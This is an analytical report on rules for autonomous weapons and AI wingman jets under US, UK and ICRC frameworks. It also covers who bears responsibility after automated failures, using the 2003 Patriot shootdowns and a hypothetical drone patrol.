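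Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, they need approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the approvers are the same except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials look for evidence that the design limits attacks to the time and area the commander intended, that it accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and that engineers can quickly correct unwanted behaviour.

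Four groups of weapons don't need this senior review.

| Exempt from senior review | Example with A and B |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | A fires only at a target the pilot selected |
| Supervised autonomous weapons defending crewed platforms or staffed bases from sudden or massed attacks | A intercepts a missile flying at the fighter |
| Supervised autonomous weapons defending deployed uncrewed vehicles | A intercepts a missile flying at B |
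| Autonomous systems using non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment | A jams a radar |

The two defensive exemptions apply only when the target is equipment, such as an incoming missile, and an operator can step in. All four groups still need legal reviews, testing and appropriate human judgement.

The first exemption applies only if the system has no mode meant to choose targets. If a programme adds such a mode later, even by changing one setting, it needs the senior review before formal development and again before fielding. Field commanders may not make that change on their own authority. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

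### The stricter rule for CCAs

The U.S. Air Force has a stricter public rule for its wingman jets. When it announced the July 2026 missile firing, it said that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides to release one.

Under the directive alone, the Air Force could seek approval for a CCA that picks its own targets, or use the defensive exemption to let a CCA protect a fighter under supervision. The Air Force's public rule excludes both options. It covers the release of "any weapon", so a pilot who only watches and can object would not satisfy it.

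The announcement also describes the operator as keeping command and control of the aircraft "at all times". An operator cannot do that when the link is broken, though the ban on autonomous firing still applies. That ban is too important to leave in a press announcement. A squadron needs it in the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may use force, and in the software that locks the weapons.

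### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and for reliable AI that people can monitor and correct. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift from prioritising governance to prioritising speed.

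As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no updated directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can check. Officials may have finished a new version without releasing it, and the memorandum separately ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues. Anyone commissioning or commanding such a system should ask the Pentagon which version applies.

Gallego (2026) set a deadline of 26 June for answers to six questions about the revision, but had received no reply when NOTUS reported on the senator's letter the following week. Besides friendly fire and harm to civilians, Gallego asked whether opponents might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon so that an ally would close its bases to US forces, and whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons in their territory. These last two questions are practical ones for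 the CCA programme, whose jets would probably operate from allied bases.

The Senate Armed Services Committee was already trying to put some of the rules into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence bill that the committee finished on 10 June. The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements that testers could check:

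- Operators must be able to supervise a system, and to intervene or stop it.
- The system must have a fail-safe way to return to manual control.
- It must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon must keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft would also write the existing review process into law and ban the use of AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. It does not specify what manual control means for a jet that has lost its link. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS covered it in June, so these provisions are evidence of what the committee wanted, not of current law.

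Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing human decisions about force into law. A law would be harder to undo than a directive, which a president can order rewritten in 90 days. The main reason for caution, given by Senator Mike Rounds, is that new technology could make a policy outdated within six months. Congress could address this by setting the principles in law and leaving technical details, such as test methods, to the directive.

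The committee also proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a similar plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the target date for starting operations is 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

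The new command's approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply. There is nothing in the published account about transferring the senior review of autonomous weapons to it. Doing so would be a bad idea, because a headquarters under pressure to field more machines shouldn't also decide whether they are safe enough.

### How Britain defines human involvement

British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the US directive, it doesn't always require a person to approve each shot. The Ministry of Defence accepts real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. It notes, for example, that a ship facing hypersonic missiles may need to open fire faster than a person can react.

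Britain also states that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any. That promise is narrower than it sounds, because the UK Government, in a submission to the United Nations, defines such weapons as ones that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. A ship's defence system that picks its own targets within preset limits would not be "fully autonomous" under this definition, though it would be autonomous under the US one.

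The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* bases British policy on meaningful human control, exercised through human involvement. It rejects a fixed list of acceptable and unacceptable ideas because design choices throughout a system's life affect whether it is safe. This gives engineers room to solve problems but makes it hard for outsiders to know in advance what Britain would refuse to build. That question will soon be practical, because the UK Government plans to have up to 24 armed drones flying with Apache helicopters by 2030, and a demonstrator for an autonomous jet that would fly with crewed fighters.

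Other governments use similar phrases. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Whether a rule specifies who must decide what, and by when, matters more than which phrase it uses.

### The Red Cross proposal and the talks in Geneva

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty with two levels of rules. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes banning weapons that are unpredictable and weapons that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with limits on their targets, area, duration, scale and the situations in which forces may use them. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains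 that a weapon is unpredictable if its operator can't predict the outcome of using force, because of the weapon's design or because it changes in use. A weapon that kept learning in flight could easily fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons.

The limit on duration would help keep a commander's advance judgements from going out of date, as they did in the calculation about civil aircraft entering the block.

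States have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has five protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and drafted elements of a possible agreement, according to the United Nations. The standard in its March 2026 draft was "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported. By August, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026).

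The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not start those negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

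Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold favours a treaty, but JURIST also reports the weaker final wording. The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write a text, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

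The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. States have agreed to draft a text, but the agreement adds no limit on any weapon before 2029, and any member can still block a binding version. Wingman jets fielded this decade will therefore probably operate under national rules and the existing law of armed conflict.

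### A treaty or national policy

The best argument for a treaty is that national policies are easy to change. Directive 3000.09 allows waivers, and the president ordered it rewritten when the stated priority was speed. A government that wants to keep a person in charge of each attack may still drop that requirement if it thinks its rivals will. Binding limits would reduce that pressure if rivals joined and complied. The ICRC adds that common rules would help developers avoid expensive redesigns, and that the ban on blinding lasers worked because states agreed to it before anyone used such weapons widely.

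The comparison with lasers has a weakness, because inspectors can examine a laser but couldn't tell a semi-autonomous jet from an autonomous one by looking at the airframe. Treaties can also lose members when threats grow. ThePrint mentions that European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because of Russian threats.

Supporters of national policy argue that it can also distinguish better than a broad ban between different situations, such as a ship defending itself from hypersonic missiles in open water and a drone searching a town. The UK Ministry of Defence warned in its 2022 policy that states will struggle to agree on technical definitions, and that weapons may outgrow or get around them. It therefore prefers shared norms and good practice. When asked in October 2026 how Britain was working with others to regulate military AI, a minister listed UN discussions, a series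 of international meetings on responsible military AI, and work with NATO, but didn't mention a treaty (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

These arguments are strongest against a treaty that tries to define autonomy. They are weaker against the ICRC's limits on targets, area and duration, because a limit such as "military aircraft only, in this block, for ten minutes" applies whatever software is on board. Investigators could check compliance afterwards against flight records if the state kept and shared them. National rules could adopt the same limits without waiting for the Geneva talks, and the record-keeping in the Senate draft would help enforce them.

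### The patrol with the link down

Suppose five minutes after the link fails, the contact turns towards the fighter. A's software now estimates a 97% chance that the contact is hostile. The patrol order still reserves the decision to fire for the pilot, who never approved this target.

The first three decisions cause no difficulty. The missile is lawful, officials approved A as a semi-autonomous system, and a five-minute failure is well within the 40 minutes testers allowed for. But nobody has decided to release a weapon at this contact, so A must not fire. A high probability can inform the pilot's decision but can't replace it. A should keep tracking the contact and trying to call, while B goes for a closer look if its lost-link rules allow.

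Other rules would sometimes give a different answer.

| Rule | Could A fire without the pilot's approval? |
|---|---|
| Patrol order | No |
| Air Force rule for CCAs | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Only if senior officials had approved A as an autonomous weapon, or waived their review, and the commander had authorised such an attack |
| UK policy | Possibly, if limits set before take-off provided enough human involvement |
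| ICRC proposal | Probably not here, because civil aircraft use the area and A's sensors had disagreed with B's |

Suppose the pilot had approved the shot ten seconds before the link failed. The patrol's lost-link rules keep an approval valid for 30 seconds, so A may fire within 20 seconds of losing the link if it has tracked the same contact throughout and no cancelling condition has occurred. A person still selected the target and decided to release the weapon. If A loses the track among other aircraft, even for a few seconds, it should treat the approval as void.

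The rule is most harmful if the contact launches a missile at the fighter. Even if A could intercept the missile, it may not fire, because the directive's defensive exemption requires a working link and the Air Force's rule forbids an autonomous shot anyway. The pilot can still manoeuvre and use the fighter's own weapons and countermeasures, which don't depend on the link to A.

A commander who finds that risk unacceptable has to deal with it before take-off, perhaps by adding a second, short-range link between the fighter and A or by keeping the fighter further from unidentified contacts. The Air Force could also change its rule and seek senior approval for a mode that attacks only incoming missiles, in a small area around the fighter and for a short time. An incoming missile has no crew and is much easier to tell apart from an airliner than a distant jet is. Testers would still have to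 show that A rarely confuses missiles with airliners, and lawyers would have to consider where the debris might fall.

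## Establishing who is responsible after a failure

A weapon that is permitted to attack only incoming missiles can still kill a pilot if its software misidentifies an aircraft as a missile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly jets after such mistakes, killing three people. The inquiries found many errors, but the US command disciplined nobody.

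### The Patriot shootdowns

The first jet was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Patriot's computer recognises missiles partly by their flight path, and the Tornado had just begun to descend towards its base. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no reply and fired.

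Several things had gone wrong before that minute. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry concluded they should have been much narrower, to match the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second type of IFF into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace.

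The crew had trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including this training, the rules of engagement and route planning for returning aircraft. The US investigation found that the crew had followed their rules and not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

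Commanders then wanted a second look before each shot, so crews kept the Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby. It couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready, writes Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, in *Patriot Wars*. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that they prepare to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

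A second battery had also reported a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), based on the official summary, reports that the matching detections made the operators increasingly confident. But *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that Patriot radars tracking the same aircraft from positions close together can create false missile tracks. The two reports may therefore have had a common cause, in which case the operators were counting the same evidence twice.

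The accounts disagree about the order that led to the launch. In the official summary, the command centre ordered a launch, but Hawley describes an officer who gave an order without realising it would cause one. An Army board recommended reprimanding that officer for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of a 2004 news report, adds that soldiers violated the procedure for readying the launchers, but that the official summary gave no details. US Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

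The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, looked for causes beyond the crews. It found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence systems shared too little information. The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the 30-day campaign involved nine engagements of enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. At that ratio, if the computer mistook one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, half of its missile alarms would be false. Still, the crews had some reason to trust the computer, because none of the nine missiles caused any damage.

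Ding attributes much of the fault to how the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, had developed the software years earlier. Operators could evaluate it only near the end of development, when changing the basic design was too expensive. Tests had already shown that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody had corrected the problem or included it in the crews' training. These test findings are stronger evidence against the programme's managers than a general complaint about complicated software, because the managers could have learned of the danger before the war.

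### What each kind of responsibility requires

The question of who was responsible for a failure can mean who should be punished, who should pay compensation, or who has to explain and fix what went wrong. The answers may differ because each kind of responsibility requires different knowledge and control.

| Who | What they may have to answer for | What it usually requires |
|---|---|---|
| State | Unlawful acts by its armed forces | A breach of the state's obligations, often without proof that any individual was at fault |
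| Commander | Their own orders, and failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes | They knew or should have known of the danger and could have acted |
| Operator | Firing, or failing to intervene | Usually intent and knowledge for a war crime, but carelessness may be enough for discipline |
| Maker | A defect, or a danger it failed to report | A defect that caused the harm, or a failure to take reasonable care, depending on the law |
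| Approving official | Allowing a system or mode into service | Access to the evidence, and the power to refuse or impose limits |

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that tort and strict liability, which usually lead to compensation, can rest on fairly simple causal control. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A criminal case against the Tornado's attackers would therefore have been weak, because they believed they were defending themselves against a missile, but that belief doesn't excuse whoever chose the overly broad criteria.

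Commanders' liability for subordinates' crimes is also hard to apply to machines, because a machine can't commit a crime. A commander can still be held responsible for choosing to use the machine, and for the area, time and limits set in the order.

Manufacturers may be hard to sue even when a defect is clear. American law generally protects a military contractor if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. In 1992, a US appeals court rejected claims over the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down, including claims against companies that had helped build the ship's weapon system. The United States later compensated the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

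Sometimes experts know about a fault that operators don't. In 1991, an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia after a timing error made a Patriot missile-defense system lose accuracy over a long period of continuous use. According to Ding, specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long. The crews had no reason to think the software was faulty, so they couldn't have corrected it.

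### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that an autonomous machine could cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), reaches this conclusion in four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do.
2. Operators normally have this control when a machine works as its maker specified, and answer for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the maker answers.
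3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the maker can predict what it will do.
4. Neither has enough control, so neither can fairly be responsible.

Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns which ground is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer can argue that the method was sound and that the rover based its decision on experience it gained on Mars.

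The third step doesn't fit A and B well, because their rules don't change during a flight. Even if engineers can't predict every choice, they can measure how often a version fails and refuse to field one that fails too often. The argument is stronger for a platform that keeps learning while in use.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, starts from the premise that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, because we owe enemies and their families at least that respect. Sparrow then imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, and considers who should be put on trial.

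| Candidate | Sparrow's reason for excluding them | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | The maker may have disclosed the risk, and an autonomous machine can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged | The programmer can still answer for poor tests or missing limits |
| Commander | It becomes less fair to blame a commander as the machine makes more of its own choices | The commander chose to use a machine with that freedom |
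| Machine | Punishment requires suffering, and a machine can't suffer in the relevant way | None for current machines |

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders don't fully control but can't take full moral responsibility for those choices.

Sparrow's argument is mainly about future machines. He accepts that current autonomous weapons resemble artillery, whose commander is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But requiring a pilot's approval doesn't completely solve the problem, because the pilot may rely on a computer's identification of the target. Both Patriot crews were in a similar position.

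### Answering for the choice to use it

The most direct reply is that people who deploy an unpredictable system are responsible for taking that risk. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance per patrol of attacking the wrong target. Over 100 independent patrols, the chance of at least one such attack is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

A commander who knows this figure can't call the attack unforeseeable, even though nobody could have predicted which patrol it would happen on. If the programme told the commander that the risk was one in a million, much of the blame moves to whoever produced or approved that number.

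This reply works well for negligence or recklessness, but it doesn't show that the commander intended the attack, so a murder charge could still be wrong. Sparrow would also object that being responsible for taking a risk is different from being responsible for the machine's particular choice. The central question is whether justice requires that somebody made that choice, or only that somebody could have prevented the risk.

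Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can establish who is responsible, because it already divides responsibility among people at different levels. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for a machine's actions. If that person has to sign before the mission, they have a strong reason to demand good tests. But they cannot control a fault that the maker has hidden, so the proposal could also make them a willing scapegoat.

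Another reply is that responsible people exist but institutions fail to hold them to account. The Patriot cases support this, because the computer followed fixed rules that people had written. Investigators could identify the poor criteria, the missing codes and the neglected test results without settling questions about free will. But the full Defense Science Board report is classified, contractors have legal protection, and many people each contributed a little. These obstacles would remain even if philosophers resolved the responsibility gap in theory.

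Still, a lack of punishment doesn't prove that justice failed. Dennis White, the F/A-18 pilot's father and a former combat pilot, told The Washington Post that he didn't hold the soldiers responsible or want them punished. Families may want an explanation more than a trial, and a state can explain what happened even if nobody committed a crime.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent the gap through design. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

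The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. For example, if a commander wants to protect civil aircraft, the system must behave differently when civil aircraft are likely to be present. The tracing condition requires every outcome to be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

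Having a person in the loop is not enough to satisfy either condition. The person might press a button whenever a light comes on, without enough information to refuse. Even someone whose action causes the shot may not understand what the system will do in response. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready was in this position.

The Patriot also failed the tracking condition in the Tornado case. Its users wanted to spare friendly aircraft, but its criteria didn't distinguish well enough between a descending jet and the missiles Iraq was likely to have. A buyer can test for this before a mission by changing a morally relevant fact, such as the amount of civil traffic, and checking whether the system becomes more cautious.

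The conditions don't settle whose reasons should prevail, which designers need to know. A commander may value the fighter more than a distant fishing boat, while the law requires care for the people on the boat. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also finds an ambiguity in the idea of meaningful human control and tries to make it easier for designers to use. Tracing an outcome to one informed person doesn't show that this person deserves all the blame.

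### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes cases in which responsibility falls on a person who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that crushes in a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. A newspaper column on the idea, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

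Military investigations can also focus on the people closest to the failure. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page official report on the Vincennes, and none to RCA, the company that developed its combat system. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers. The people responsible for its confusing steering software weren't held accountable, although safety investigators concluded that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely.

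Operators can still be partly to blame when a design is bad. The McCain's captain had switched the steering system to a backup mode that removed some safeguards, and the crew were tired and poorly trained on the system. To judge a person's share of the blame fairly, investigators need to establish what that person saw, what they understood and what they could still have changed.

### The records an investigator needs

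The British board had the Tornado's accident recorder, the wreckage and witness statements, but could give only the most likely explanation for the IFF failure. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents. An adaptive team needs better records because its behaviour depends on messages and software that leave no trace in wreckage.

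| Record | What it can settle | Example from the Patriot cases |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Whether a sensor or message was wrong | The missing IFF reply |
| Fused tracks | How the software combined the inputs | The false missile track |
| Software version and settings | Which rules were in force | The criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and automatic mode |
| Orders | What people authorised | "Bring your launchers to ready" |
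| Displays | What people could have known | The missile symbol on the crew's screen |
| Interventions | Who tried to change the outcome, and when | Any attempt to stop the interceptor in flight |

With these records, investigators can load the same software version, feed it the same inputs and see whether it makes the same decision. They can then change one item at a time. If a Patriot with narrower criteria no longer classified the Tornado as a missile, this would be good evidence that the criteria helped cause the shootdown. The recorder must also store any random numbers the software used, or the replay may differ from the original run.

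Storage is rarely the main obstacle. Compressed video at 10 megabits per second takes up 18 gigabytes over a four-hour flight, which fits on a cheap memory card, though raw radar data can be far larger. Each jet has to keep its own record while the link is down, and it should store the messages it sends and receives. If one jet sinks, another's recorder may then still hold part of its evidence. Their clocks also need to agree, because a two-second difference could lead investigators to conclude wrongly that a warning arrived before a shot.

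The maker may need to help interpret the records but has an interest in the result, so the armed force should keep a sealed copy that independent experts can read. Crews should know in advance who will see their data. People may speak more openly to an inquiry into the cause if a separate inquiry handles discipline.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A dispute about fighting in Libya in 2020 shows how little outsiders can establish without these records. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government had pursued retreating opponents with armed drones and weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that explodes on impact. The panel described these as lethal autonomous weapons programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

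The panel didn't identify a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, or anyone killed in such an attack, though many news stories reported that a machine had hunted people on its own for the first time. The head of STM, the manufacturer, said the drone couldn't select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had a commercial reason to deny an unlawful or uncontrolled attack, though it had also advertised the drone's machine-learning software.

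Wreckage could prove that a Kargu-2 was there, but not which mode it was in. If an operator picked out a truck on a video screen, that person made the central decision. If a commander sent the drone to search an area without a communications link, the commander and whoever approved that mode bear much more of the responsibility. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without public records of the software settings, orders and video. The reports are therefore weak evidence that an autonomous killing took place, though they are good evidence of concern about such weapons.

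### Tracing the shares in the patrol

Suppose the patrol's rules had been looser than those in the original order. Senior officials had approved a mode that lets A protect the fighter without asking, and the commander had switched it on. If A can't reach the pilot, it may fire at a contact that is closing on the fighter and is more than 95% likely to be hostile.

The link to the fighter fails, but A and B can still communicate. A's radar flags the contact, and A sends the flag to B, whose camera shows only cloud. B sends the flag back as part of its own track. As in the earlier example of double counting, A's software counts the flag a second time, which raises the probability that the contact is hostile from 67% to 97%, and A fires. The contact is a small civil aircraft, and the two people on board die.

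Investigators replay the flight without B's message. The probability stays at 67% and A doesn't fire, so the double counting helped cause the deaths. They then look at who could have prevented it.

The makers of the mission software bear much of the responsibility if they failed to label the source of each report or never tested what happens when a report comes back to its sender. They bear more of it if an engineer had seen the fault and the company said nothing. If A's and B's software came from different companies, each company may argue that its product met the specification. The office that wrote the specification then has to explain why it let a blended track count as new evidence.

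The approving officials share the blame if they had test results showing the fault, or if they approved the mode without any test of repeated reports. They are less to blame if the maker gave them false results. Signing the form required by Directive 3000.09 wouldn't excuse them from reading the evidence.

The commander chose to use the mode near civil aircraft. Even if the software worked perfectly, a 95% threshold would allow some shots with a one-in-20 chance of killing harmless people. The commander could also have required B to get a clear picture first. The staff who prepared the mission also matter, because they kept the starting assumption that one contact in ten was hostile. Had they assumed one in 100, which might suit a busy civil route, the calculated probability that the contact was hostile would have been only 77%, even with the flag counted twice, and A would not have fired.

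The pilot has little or no responsibility for the shot because they had no way to foresee or stop it. That would change if the pilot had ignored an earlier warning about repeated reports. An inquiry that began by asking why the pilot "lost control" of A could easily turn the pilot into a moral crumple zone.

The state must investigate and explain the deaths, and must pay compensation if the attack broke its obligations. It can't pass that duty to A. Grounding the aircraft or deleting its software may prevent another death, but neither would punish anyone.

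These shares of responsibility don't need to add up to 100%. The maker can be fully responsible for hiding a fault, and the commander fully responsible for accepting a reckless threshold, because they made separate decisions and either could have prevented the deaths by deciding differently.

Different facts would change who was responsible. If the original patrol order had been in force and an overnight update had disabled the weapons lock, most of the responsibility would move to the people who wrote, tested and approved the update. If the pilot had approved the shot just before the link failed, the investigators would need to know what the fighter's display had shown. A pilot who saw "97% hostile, two sensors agree" had been misled, although automation bias might also have played a part. The pilot would bear much more responsibility for approving the shot if the display had read "one radar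 report, camera blocked by cloud".
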